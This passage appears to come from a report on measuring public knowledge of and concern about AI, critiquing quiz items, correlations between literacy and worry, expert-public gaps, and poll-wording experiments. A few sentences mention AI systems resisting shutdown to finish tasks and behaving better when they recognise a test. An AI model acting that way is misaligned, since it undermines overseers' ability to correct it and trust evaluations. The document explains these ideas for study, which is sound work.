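- *Retrain it so that it stops refusing (correct)*
- *Use it only while the company's computers are running*
- *Nothing harmful, because nobody can change the training*
- *Use it only for tasks that the company approves*

A police officer who has spent years on AI-assisted fraud might get this question wrong, because it tests one technical fact about one kind of misuse. The question may also go out of date if developers find ways to make refusals much harder to remove. And the right answer is the most alarming one, so a person who always chose the scariest option would score the point without knowing anything. A fair test would need about as many questions where the right answer is reassuring as questions where it is alarming.

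The second question is about loss of control.

*Some researchers argue that an advanced AI might resist being switched off even if nobody designed it to. What is their main reason?*

- *It could not finish its task if it were switched off (correct)*
- *It would become conscious and fear death*
- *All computers have a circuit that protects them*
- *Its developers would be sure to hide an instruction to survive*

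A sceptic may object that the question rewards people for knowing a bad argument. The wording partly addresses this, because a person can say what the researchers' reason is without accepting it, but the test should also include a question about the sceptics' best argument. The second option is also partly true, because a language model has learned from stories in which machines fear death and might imitate those machines without being conscious. Anyone who has seen one video on the subject could recognise the right answer without being able to explain it.

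The third is about safety testing.

*Before releasing an AI system, testers ask it for dangerous instructions 1,000 times in similar ways. It refuses every time. What have they learned?*

- *It will usually refuse requests like these but might not refuse different ones (correct)*
- *It does not know the instructions*
- *It will refuse every dangerous request*
- *Nothing, because tests cannot reveal anything about AI*

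Even for similar requests, 1,000 refusals in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million requests. People can answer this question correctly without knowing anything about AI. Experienced test-takers will notice that the right option is the longest and most careful one, and the same reasoning also applies to testing brakes. Scores might therefore mostly reflect education. Experts might also want an option saying that the system could have recognised the test and behaved better than usual.

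Some of these faults would show up in a trial. Researchers could ask a panel of AI optimists and pessimists to answer the questions, and drop any on which the two sides disagreed. They could then give the rest to a few hundred people and estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination. They could also repeat the check that Hornberger and colleagues ran for men and women, this time comparing worried people with calm people. If worried people did better on a question than calm people with the same total score, the question would be measuring worry as well as knowledge, and the researchers should rewrite or drop it.

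## Whether people who know more worry less

An engineer at an AI company may believe that the public would calm down if it understood the technology, while a campaigner may believe that it would be alarmed. A survey that includes both a knowledge test and several questions about worry could compare at least three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Overall worry as test scores rise | Worry about particular dangers |
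|---|---|---|
| Ignorance breeds fear | Falls | Falls for nearly all of them |
| Knowledge reveals danger | Rises | Rises for nearly all of them |
| Knowledge changes which dangers people worry about | Could rise, fall or stay flat | Falls for some and rises for others |

The first hypothesis, that people who know more worry less, is the deficit model applied to AI. A single question about worry can't rule out the third, that knowledge raises some fears and lowers others, because those changes may cancel out. Knowledge may also be unrelated to worry, in which case no fear would rise or fall with it.

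### People who say they know a lot

*AI literacy and AI anxiety in nursing students* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,482 students at 11 universities in Sichuan, China, using the AILS, the 12-item self-rating scale, and a 21-item scale of anxiety about AI. Students who rated their AI literacy higher tended to report less anxiety. The correlation was −0.43, which is strong for this kind of survey.

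Confidence alone could produce this correlation. A confident student will tend to agree that they can use AI to work more efficiently and to disagree that AI makes them anxious. If confidence correlated at 0.7 with the literacy score and at −0.62 with the anxiety score (invented figures), the two scores would correlate at −0.43 (0.7 × −0.62) even if nobody in the sample knew anything about AI.

The study also measured self-efficacy, meaning students' belief in their own ability to use AI. Self-efficacy correlated at 0.51 with literacy and at −0.43 with anxiety. Holding it constant shrinks the correlation between literacy and anxiety to about −0.28. The remaining correlation could come from knowledge, or from confidence that the self-efficacy scale missed. One of the four parts of the anxiety scale is about learning to use AI, so some students may have scored high because they found AI difficult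 rather than because they worried about what it might do to the world.

Comparing students with and without formal AI training is also a weak test. The trained students scored 74.9 on anxiety and the untrained students 77.3, a difference small enough to be chance. But the trained students also rated their literacy only 2.4 points higher on a scale from 12 to 84. Even if the −0.43 were entirely due to literacy reducing anxiety, a gain that small should lower anxiety by only about 1.8 points. Either the training taught little, or the AILS doesn't measure what it taught.

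In the study of German adults, self-rated understanding had a correlation of only 0.12 with scores on a real test. If AILS scores were as weakly correlated with knowledge, the nursing result would be consistent with any correlation between tested knowledge and anxiety from −0.95 to 0.84. The extremes are implausible, but the range shows how little a self-rating can reveal about knowledge.

A second study using self-ratings found a relationship in the other direction. Na, Liu and Yan (2026), in *A double-edged impact of AI literacy on consumers' willingness*, surveyed 441 consumers in China. Those who rated their own AI literacy higher tended to see slightly more risk in AI (a correlation of 0.10) and to believe much more strongly that it benefits society (0.66).

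The study then estimated how each belief connected literacy to willingness to use AI. Each extra point of literacy, on a seven-point scale, was associated with 0.26 points more perceived risk, and each point of perceived risk with 0.12 points less willingness to use a chatbot. Multiplying the two gives −0.03, the difference in willingness associated with each point of literacy through perceived risk. The figure through social good was 0.32, about ten times as large. For medical AI, the figure through risk was −0.08, and the figure through social good was too small to distinguish from zero.

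The correlation of 0.10 is weak enough that a habit of agreeing with statements could explain it, since every scale asked for agreement. But the difference in sign between the two studies may also be real, because the nursing students reported a feeling while the consumers judged whether AI carries risks. A confident person can recognise many risks without being anxious about them.

### People who took a test

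Kennedy and colleagues also asked the people who took Pew's six-question test in December 2022 how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life.

| Test score | More concerned than excited | Equally both | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six right | 31% | 47% | 21% |
| Three to five right | 39% | 46% | 14% |
| Two or fewer right | 42% | 43% | 12% |

Concern fell as scores rose, but even people who got all six questions right were more often concerned than excited. The same people answered both sets of questions, and about 25% of those who were concerned got full marks, compared with about 33% of everyone else. Concern is therefore a very weak predictor of a person's score on this test.

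Other differences between the groups may explain some of the pattern. Full marks were much more common among people with a postgraduate degree (53%) than among those who had not gone beyond high school (14%). Income showed a similar gap. People over 65 scored lowest of any age group, and older people are also more concerned about AI. The published table doesn't hold age, education or income constant, so it can't show whether, of two people of the same age and schooling, the one who knows more would worry less.

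*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) used a harder test and asked about fear directly. In one of its seven studies, 1,000 people on Prolific answered 17 multiple-choice questions about AI. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they feared that AI would turn against humans, make them obsolete, take away their humanity or weaken their connections with each other. Each extra correct answer went with 0.09 points less fear, so someone who got five more questions right would be about half a point less afraid.

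The low scorers were also slightly more interested in using AI. In a separate poll of 301 people, 64% predicted the opposite, that people who know more about AI would want to use it more. Tully and colleagues attribute the low scorers' interest to a sense of magic. People who don't know how a program can write a funny story without having a sense of humour are more likely to feel awe, which makes AI attractive to them. The low scorers were more interested even though they feared AI more and thought it less capable. When the researchers held fear and perceived capability constant, the link between low knowledge and interest became stronger.

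Willingness to use AI is therefore a poor measure of how little people worry about it. Its relationship to knowledge depends on how a study measures knowledge, since the Chinese consumers who rated their own AI literacy highly were more willing to use AI, not less. The two studies also differ in country and products, so the measure may not be the only reason their results differ.

Trust can mislead in the same way. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people looking for health information, found that participants who knew least about how language models work trusted them most. A person could trust a chatbot's advice on back pain and still fear that future AI systems will take over.

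The correlations with worry look like this (the last two are rough calculations from published results):

| Study | Measure of knowledge | Measure of worry | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Self-rating | Anxiety about AI | −0.43 |
| Na and colleagues | Self-rating | Perceived risk | 0.10 |
| Tully and colleagues | 17-question test | Fear for humanity | −0.11 |
| Kennedy and colleagues | Six-question test | More concerned than excited | −0.09 |

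The two knowledge tests gave similar results, although they used different questions and samples. People who know more about AI are a little less worried, but test scores account for only about 1% of the differences in worry. This is weak support for the idea that people fear AI because they don't understand it. Neither test covered the arguments about misuse or loss of control in any depth, so knowledge of those arguments could be related to worry differently.

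### Experts and the public

People who work on AI know far more about it than the highest scorers on a six-question quiz. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared 5,410 American adults with 1,013 experts in the second half of 2024. It found that 51% of the public were more concerned than excited, compared with 15% of the experts, while 11% of the public and 47% of the experts were more excited than concerned.

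The gap is much smaller for some dangers than for others:

| Extremely or very concerned about | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Job losses | 56% | 25% |

This fits the third hypothesis better than the first, which predicts that experts would be calmer about nearly everything. But experts were not clearly more worried than the public about any of the four dangers. They were less worried about some and about as worried about the others. On some other questions, experts were more pessimistic. They were far more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers (62%, against 33% of the public), and in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel they gave a higher chance of a major AI disaster by 2050 than the public did.

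Experts differ from the public in what they stand to gain from AI as well as in what they know, so the overall gap between them doesn't show that the public is mistaken. Some 76% of the experts thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public, and both groups could be right. A call-centre worker has good reason not to share the excitement of a machine-learning researcher whose salary AI raises.

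Experts' views also seem to depend on where they work. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The company employees may have seen careful safety work that outsiders never see, or they may find it hard to think badly of their employers.

Selection could create a gap in worry between experts and the public even if nobody changed their mind. People who dislike AI are less likely to choose a career in it. Pew found its experts by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, so a researcher who left the field because AI alarmed them might not be on the list. Pew also left the experts' answers unweighted because nobody knows the make-up of the whole profession.

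Gender explains a small part of the gap. Among the experts, 63% of men, 36% of women and 56% overall expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, which implies that about three-quarters of the experts were men. If half had been women, the overall figure would have been about 50%, still far above the public's 17%.

Values are harder to adjust for. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) compared 3,524 American adults with 425 students finishing a graduate course in AI. The students were less averse to risk in general, less sceptical of technology, less individualistic and more egalitarian. In the public sample, these four values strongly predicted attitudes to AI. The result for scepticism about technology is partly circular, because one item in that scale was "I am worried about where all this technology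 is leading", and anyone who agreed with AI in mind was already reporting their attitude to AI. The other three values don't have this problem.

People can also agree about the risk and disagree about whether it is worth taking. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) examined how both groups judged AI overall and found that experts gave risk less weight relative to benefit than the public did. Facts about neural networks can't settle how much weight risk should get.

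Both groups of experts were optimistic about AI, but neither was hostile to regulation. The graduate students were much keener on using AI than the public was, but almost exactly as supportive of government regulation. In the Pew surveys, 56% of experts and about six in ten members of the public were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

AI experts also vary in how well they know research on AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked them how familiar they were with particular ideas from the field. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to avoid being switched off. The least concerned experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. Learning about the ideas may make experts more concerned, but the lack of concern may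 also come first, since people who find the whole subject silly have little reason to read about it.

### Knowledge and political identity

The law professor Dan Kahan and colleagues found a more complicated relationship in research on climate change. For a 2012 article in *Nature Climate Change*, they tested about 1,500 Americans on science and numeracy and asked them how serious a risk climate change posed. Overall, people with higher scores were very slightly less concerned. But concern rose a little with scores among people with egalitarian and communal values and fell among people who favoured hierarchy and individual responsibility, so the two groups were most divided at the highest scores.

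Kahan attributed the split to people using their reasoning skills to defend their own group's position. Critics reply that it could also arise if both sides reasoned honestly but trusted different sources. Either way, a correlation near zero doesn't show that knowledge is irrelevant, because knowledge might raise worry in half the population and lower it in the other half.

Kahan also found that political identity could affect people's answers on the knowledge test itself. A true-or-false question on whether humans are causing global warming mostly measured which side people were on. In later work, Kahan put the words "climate scientists believe" in front of such statements, which let both conservatives and liberals show what they knew without endorsing it. Even so, people who did well on this test were more polarised about whether humans cause warming than people who did badly. On an AI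 test, a statement such as "AI could escape human control" could also measure identity more than knowledge, so it would be safer to ask what certain researchers argue.

So far, AI has not clearly shown this pattern. On Pew's 2022 test, 28% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats answered every question correctly, and Kennedy and colleagues saw no meaningful difference between the parties. Neither party has been consistently more concerned, either. *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), a reposted Pew analysis, reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats are more concerned than excited, after several years in which Republicans were more concerned. On the narrower question of whether AI could end humanity, YouGov found that liberals have become much more worried than conservatives since 2023, which may mean the issue is starting to divide the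 parties.

Party averages can't show whether Kahan's pattern holds for AI, however, because the pattern appears only if worry rises with knowledge in one party and falls, or rises less, in the other. The 2022 Pew survey recorded test scores, concern and party, but the published results don't show concern by score within each party. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a German survey of 1,506 people that recorded voting intentions and fear of AI becoming uncontrollable. Political alignment helped predict whether people wanted legal requirements for AI. But the survey asked people how well informed they felt, so it couldn't distinguish those who knew more from those who were just more confident. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, notes that few studies have looked at political orientation.

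### What needs an experiment

At least on the subjects tested so far, both the worried and the unworried include many informed and many uninformed people. Correlations from knowledge tests are good enough to reject the common claims that most worried people know nothing about AI and that nearly everyone who learns about it becomes worried.

A correlation between knowledge and worry can't show what would happen if people learned more. In December 2022, 31% of Americans who had heard a lot about AI were more concerned than excited, compared with 39% of those who had heard a little. *Concerns About Artificial Intelligence on the Rise*, from America's New Majority Project, reports that Pew found these figures had risen to 47% and 58% the following summer. People who had heard more were less concerned in both surveys, but Campus Technology's *Pew Research* (2023) reported that awareness and concern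 had grown together across the country. If hearing about AI calmed people, we would have expected concern to fall as awareness grew.

The small negative correlation could have three explanations. Learning about AI may reduce fear. Fear may put people off learning about it. Or something else, such as education or enjoying new technology, may separately increase knowledge and reduce fear. Interviewing the same people several times would help show whether knowledge or fear changed first, but only an experiment that gives randomly chosen people a lesson can rule out the third explanation.

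Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose the correlation of −0.1 exists entirely because knowledge reduces worry, and a lesson raises knowledge by half a standard deviation (enough to move an average person ahead of about 69% of the untaught group). Worry should then fall by only a twentieth of a standard deviation. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, researchers would need about 6,300 people in each group. Also measuring everyone's worry before the lesson could reduce that number to about 2,300 if people's answers are fairly stable (a correlation of 0.8 between the two rounds).

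The result would also depend on what the lesson taught. An hour on how language models predict words might weaken the sense of magic that Tully and colleagues describe, but learning how criminals use these models might frighten people who had never thought about it. Both lessons could be accurate, and both groups would know more about AI.

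## Experiments that change the wording

Random assignment is easy when only the question varies. In a split-ballot experiment, a survey gives randomly chosen groups different wordings of one question and compares the answers. Because the groups are random, they should be alike in age, politics, knowledge of AI and everything else, apart from small accidental differences. If one group then supports a policy more than the other by a margin too large to be due to chance, the wording must have caused the difference.

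The experiment shows only the net effect, since nobody knows how each person would have answered the other wording. A gap of ten points means at least 10% of people would have answered differently, but the share is higher if some people moved in each direction. Groups of 500 can also differ by about six points by chance.

Pollsters routinely randomise parts of their surveys. For its February survey on AI, Pew Research Center (2026) assigned each panel member to one of two forms and reversed the order of the answers on many questions, so that some people saw "very positive" first and others saw it last. It recorded the order each person saw, which lets researchers check whether the order affected their answers.

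Researchers can vary the term a survey uses, the arguments it includes, the answer options or the material people read beforehand. A different term may bring a different technology to mind. An argument or article may give people a reason to change their view, while new answer options may let them express a view they already had.

### "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics"

The political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested the effect of terms in a survey of 2,000 Americans, which they published in 2019, well before ChatGPT. GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI*, a chapter of their report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how they assigned each person one of four terms and asked which of ten technologies used it. They left the terms undefined. All ten technologies used AI or machine learning. GovAI's *Appendix B* gives the full results, including these:

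| Technology | "AI" | "Automation" | "Machine learning" | "Robotics" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual assistants | 63% | 67% | 59% | 45% |
| Driverless cars and trucks | 56% | 68% | 53% | 60% |
| Industrial robots | 40% | 65% | 37% | 68% |
| Google Search | 36% | 52% | 45% | 22% |
| Netflix or Amazon recommendations | 28% | 45% | 38% | 18% |

The term made a clear difference for nine of the ten technologies. The exception was social robots, which about six in ten people picked regardless of the term.

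Some of these differences make sense, since a factory robot is a better example of automation than of AI, but the Google Search figures don't. Machine learning is one way of building AI, so anything that uses machine learning uses AI. Yet more people said Google Search used machine learning (45%) than AI (36%). If the groups were alike, roughly one person in ten would have given contradictory answers to the two questions. A wording experiment can therefore reveal a gap in knowledge when one answer logically implies the other.

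Carelessness explains some of the results in the table. Among people asked about robotics, 32% did not pick "industrial robots", although both terms contain "robot". GovAI's *Appendix C* reports that people who finished the survey unusually fast or slowly were more likely to miss such items.

Zhang and Dafoe also used a statement from a 2017 European Union survey, that robots and AI "require careful management". They randomly assigned Americans to a version about AI, robots or both. Agreement was 84% for AI, 82% for robots and 82% for both, so the term made little difference. In the EU, 88% had agreed with the original statement. Agreement was lower in the US partly because 12% of Americans said they didn't know, compared with 5% of people in the EU.

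The same 2,000 people took part in both experiments. Their idea of what counts as AI was patchy, and most thought that Google Search didn't use it, but they overwhelmingly wanted AI to be managed carefully. Few people would deny that any powerful technology needs careful management. The agreement was stable because the statement was easy to accept and didn't require a shared idea of what AI was.

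### Support for a pause

In March 2023 an open letter from more than 1,000 technology leaders called for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. A YouGov poll soon afterwards described the letter, including its fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", and found 69% support for a pause. Critics of the poll suspected that this description had pushed people towards saying yes, so YouGov split its next sample of 1,000 at random between three wordings. The first gave no arguments, the second repeated the original description, and the third added a reply from the letter's critics that it overstated the risks and threatened useful research.

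Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 Americans on Prolific a similar question that month and adjusted the results to match the population. It told respondents only that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, and briefly gave the view of others who disagreed.

| Survey, April 2023 | Arguments in the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, first poll | For a pause | 69% | 13% |
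| YouGov, second poll, group 1 | None | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov, second poll, group 2 | For a pause | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, second poll, group 3 | For and against | 60% | 20% |
| Rethink Priorities | For and against | 51% | 25% |

YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, at least among the versions it tested. That conclusion is fair, but each group had about 333 people, so the effect of adding the letter could plausibly have been anything from a 3-point fall to an 11-point rise.

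The two polls differed by eight points on the identically worded question, twice the largest gap between the three wordings in the second poll. Something other than the wording must have affected the answers. The second poll took place slightly later, covered only citizens and first asked about the causes of human extinction.

Rethink Priorities suggested that its lower figure, 51%, might be due to its more neutral wording. Wording may explain part of the difference, but YouGov's version with no arguments still got 57%. The two organisations also recruited people differently and offered different answer options. With separate surveys, such as the rival polls on California's AI safety bill SB 1047, nobody can tell how much of the gap between them comes from the wording.

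Other pause questions differ even more. AI Impacts, a research group that collects these polls, lists one from 2023 in which 49% supported a "legally enforced" pause on advanced AI research. In summer 2025, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reported 67% in favour of pausing until stronger regulations were in place. That October the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found just under two-thirds in favour of pausing until developers prove that AI is safe. Support may have grown since 2023, or people may find a pause more reasonable when the question gives a condition for ending it. A survey that randomly assigned respondents the 2023 or 2025 wordings could show how much the condition matters.

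### Concern and daily worry

Rethink Priorities also asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and society. About 72% said a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% said a lot or more. Yet in YouGov's polls that month, 46% were concerned that AI would end the human race.

As Rethink Priorities pointed out, "concerned" can reflect how likely or how terrible a person thinks an outcome is, as well as how anxious they feel about it, whereas a question about worry in daily life mostly measures anxiety. If the two words meant the same thing, these results would be strange, because extinction is only one of AI's possible negative effects. A person can sensibly be concerned about house fires and go weeks without worrying about one. So it is probably wrong to conclude that 46% of the population is losing sleep over AI.

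This was another comparison between separate surveys. A pollster could properly test the effect of wording by asking half a sample how concerned they are about AI and the other half how much they worry about it day to day.

YouGov's second poll gave stronger evidence that people's answers were unsettled. Before the poll named any causes, 43% of respondents said they were concerned about the end of the human race. Later, 66% said they were concerned that nuclear weapons would cause it. At least 23% of respondents must therefore have expressed concern about nuclear weapons ending humanity after saying they were not concerned about it ending at all. Naming the cause may have reminded them of a danger they had forgotten, in which case they had considered their second answer more carefully. Or it may have prompted a concern that did not last beyond the question.

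### What the alternatives are

In June 2026 an advocacy group that favours more caution about AI offered 1,007 likely voters several choices between two policies. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports these results, among others:

| Choice | First policy | Second policy | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
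| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |

Support for the ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed, but this doesn't show that people were confused. Someone who likes standards best, a ban second and no regulation least would choose the ban in the first row and reject it in the second. The AI Policy Institute itself interprets the 63% as a rejection of having no rules, which seems right. Quoting the 63% without the alternative would mislead readers about how many people want a ban.

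Small differences in the answer options and in how AI is described may also change whether the public looks hopeful. In January 2023, a Monmouth University poll found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, 41% expected more harm, and 46% expected equal amounts. Three months later, Rethink Priorities found that 48% expected more good, 31% more harm, and 19% an even balance. Rethink Priorities offered more levels of good and harm to choose from, while Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which could make people imagine a hostile machine. Either difference could have contributed to the gap, as could the different samples.

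### Reading an article first

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found that the audience's estimates of extinction risk rose, but everyone there had chosen to attend and heard the same talk. An experiment can instead give randomly chosen people different things to read.

In May 2024, researchers gave some Americans a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI and others a parallel article on its risks, while a control group read only a short definition. About 3,000 people then rated AI's likely effects on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life, from 1 (negative) to 7 (positive). Readers of the benefits article gave ratings 0.4 points higher than the control group's, and readers of the risks article gave ratings 0.8 points lower. The risks article also increased support for federal regulation by 0.2 points on a seven-point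 scale, but the benefits article didn't reduce it.

The articles covered the same subjects as the questions, so people could have changed their ratings just by repeating what they had read. The comparison with the control group was also flawed, because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to skim. That left 1,330 people in the control group and 829 and 877 in the two article groups. If the groups started out equal in size, the article groups each lost more than a third of their members, and those who remained were probably more patient than the control group. The 1.2-point gap between the two articles is safer evidence, because the 30-second rule applied to both groups.

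Shorter messages seem to have less effect. In a 2021 experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, 58% of people who saw no message supported developing AI, compared with 59% of those who read one hopeful sentence and 55% of those who read a sentence warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity".

### Human-like language

Some critics argue that writers mislead the public when they describe AI systems as thinking or deciding. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 815 Americans on Prolific. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages from published articles. Some read about language models and others about recommendation systems, in either human-like or plainer language. The human-like version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions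 they do", while the plainer version referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

The language had little effect. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including views on whether humans might lose control of AI, and was inconclusive on the other. People may already be so used to reading that computers "think" that one more example makes no difference. The study couldn't rule out a gradual effect from years of such language.

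A fifth group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues conclude that content may matter more than style.

The result for society is convincing. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if views had changed than if they hadn't, a ratio called a Bayes factor. For safety testing the Bayes factor was 37, but the researchers asked different questions before and after the reading. Everyone got the two sets in the same order, so a harder second set could have lowered confidence even if the articles had no effect.

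Agreement that humans could lose control of AI did not clearly change, which is surprising if the articles mainly taught people how a catastrophe could happen. The articles may instead have left readers with a worse impression of AI in general, though 97 people are too few to be sure.

### Do stories about extinction distract from present harms?

Some researchers and journalists worry that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people on Prolific. They preregistered the experiments, publishing their hypotheses and plans in advance.

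| Experiment (2024) | Participants | What people rated |
|---|---|---|
| February | 3,000 in the US | Whether AI is capable of causing each outcome |
| May | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood and impact of each outcome |
| June | 4,800 in the US | All three |

Each experiment randomly assigned people to read either nothing or five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in content but not style.

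Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such disasters by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, although the June rise could be chance. This is evidence against the idea that the headlines distract people from immediate harms.

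One result did suggest distraction. In May, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the experiments, so three or four would look significant by chance even if nothing had any effect. After they corrected for this, the May result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. In June, with more participants, the ratings were an estimated 0.11 points higher, which was also compatible with no change. The evidence is therefore against a large distraction effect on these ratings, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

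The experiments also suggest that people distinguish existential risk from immediate harm. The headlines changed ratings of existential risk more than ratings of immediate harm, and a factor analysis placed the two sets of ratings on separate factors. If people were responding only from a general mood about AI, the headlines would have changed both about equally. The Clearer Thinking study found one dominant factor behind 16 concerns, but it measured only how concerned people were, while Hoes and Gilardi asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

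Participants consistently thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. The likelihood question covered only the next ten years, so this doesn't mean they dismissed extinction.

People rating risks also don't have to choose between them. They can give both kinds of risk a 9 out of 10, but a newspaper can't put every story on its front page and a government can't fund everything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, notes that the experiments don't settle what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulation. Asking people to divide $100 between preventing different harms would test distraction more closely than separate ratings do, but it still wouldn't show what governments do.

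Campaigners ask instead whether the same stories persuade anyone to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk had the least. They recommend vivid stories of present harm, partly because people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They say such stories are useful regardless of how common the harms are. A campaign that followed this advice could worry people and make their estimates of the risk less accurate.

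### What a shift proves

Rethink Priorities warned that questions about a subject as new as AI might produce "pseudo-opinions", or non-attitudes. A large shift in answers between wordings, often taken as evidence of pseudo-opinions, is a bad sign only if the new wording gave people no reason to answer differently.

| | Answers shift | Answers hardly shift |
|---|---|---|
| Good reason to answer differently | A ban on stronger AI, depending on the alternative | AI's effect on jobs over 10, 20 or 50 years |
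| No good reason | Whether Google Search uses "AI" or "machine learning" | Human-like or plain descriptions of AI |

The jobs example comes from another experiment by Zhang and Dafoe, who asked whether AI would create or eliminate jobs. They randomly assigned people to a version about the next 10, 20 or 50 years, or one with no date, and found no detectable difference between the answers. Some people may have had a considered view that applied to every period, but forty extra years of progress ought to matter to many people. The stable average may mean that people ignored the date, so in this case a shift would have been a better sign of understanding.

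Rethink Priorities asked the same people about two periods, and 9% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, compared with 22% within 50. Respondents could therefore take dates into account, but being asked both questions made it obvious that the date was important.

A shift in answers is stronger evidence of a problem when there is no good reason for it. For example, the public's median estimate of extinction risk fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million when the question changed. Shifts that follow new information are harder to judge. Someone who supports a pause less after reading the critics' case may have learned something, or may be agreeing with the last thing they read. Asking them again a month later, without the article, would help show which, as would asking them to explain the critics' argument.

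Consistent answers don't prove understanding either, since someone who has already decided that all computers are evil may answer the same way whatever the wording.

A survey could combine a wording experiment with a knowledge test to see whether informed people respond differently, but it would need a large sample. Suppose that adding a one-sided argument moves support by 14 points among people with low scores and 6 points among people with high scores (invented figures). An 80% chance of detecting the average shift of 10 points would require about 800 people, while the same chance of detecting the 8-point difference between the groups would require nearly 5,000. The argument would also need to be weak, because well-informed people should change their minds when they hear a good argument that is new to them.

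## Comparing countries

Pollsters who ask about AI in several countries have to translate their questions, so the wording can't stay constant. Respondents in different countries also know different AI products, and they may answer online in one country and in person in another. Any of these differences could make one country look more worried than another.

Even so, most of the big international surveys find rich Western countries among the most negative about AI. In September 2026 Gallup published the first results of a study it is running with Microsoft, which sells AI products. Positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries covered so far (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*), and the exceptions were the US, Egypt and Palestine (Antipov, 2026, *Опрос Gallup показал разрыв между массовым использованием ИИ и страхом*).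 The seven countries with the largest shares of worried people were the US (74%), the Netherlands (67%), Canada (64%), the UK (63%), New Zealand (61%), Ireland (60%) and Malta (57%). Gallup called this the "Paradox of the Worried West", because these countries also use AI more than most.

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found a similar divide across 32 countries. People in Asia and Latin America were more likely to be excited about products that use AI, while people in Europe and North America were more likely to be nervous.

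Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports answers from 25 countries to the question Pew uses in the US. A median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited. Concern was highest in the US, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, at roughly half of adults in each. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that concern was lowest in South Korea (16%) and India (19%), and notes that Italy matched the US, despite the headline. Pew asked again in 37 countries in 2026, and *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that concern is especially widespread in high-income countries.

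The World Risk Poll, which Gallup conducts for a British charity, the Lloyd's Register Foundation, has the widest coverage. In 2019 Gallup asked more than 150,000 people in 142 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. Neudert, Knuutila and Howard (2020) found that 49% of people in Latin America and 47% in North America expected harm, compared with 25% in Southeast Asia and 11% in East Asia.

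Latin America is one of the regions more excited about AI in the Ipsos survey, but it was the most fearful in the 2019 World Risk Poll. Brazil ranks near the top for concern in Pew's survey. Opinion may have changed since 2019, but the surveys also asked different questions of different people.

### What each survey asked, and whom

| Survey | Countries | How it reached people | What it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
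| Gallup, 2026 | 37 so far | Mostly by telephone or face to face | Whether AI makes them feel each of several emotions (yes or no) |
| Ipsos, 2026 | 32 | Mostly online | Whether they agree that AI products make them excited, and nervous |
| Pew, 2025 | 25 | Telephone, face to face and online | More concerned, more excited, or equally both |
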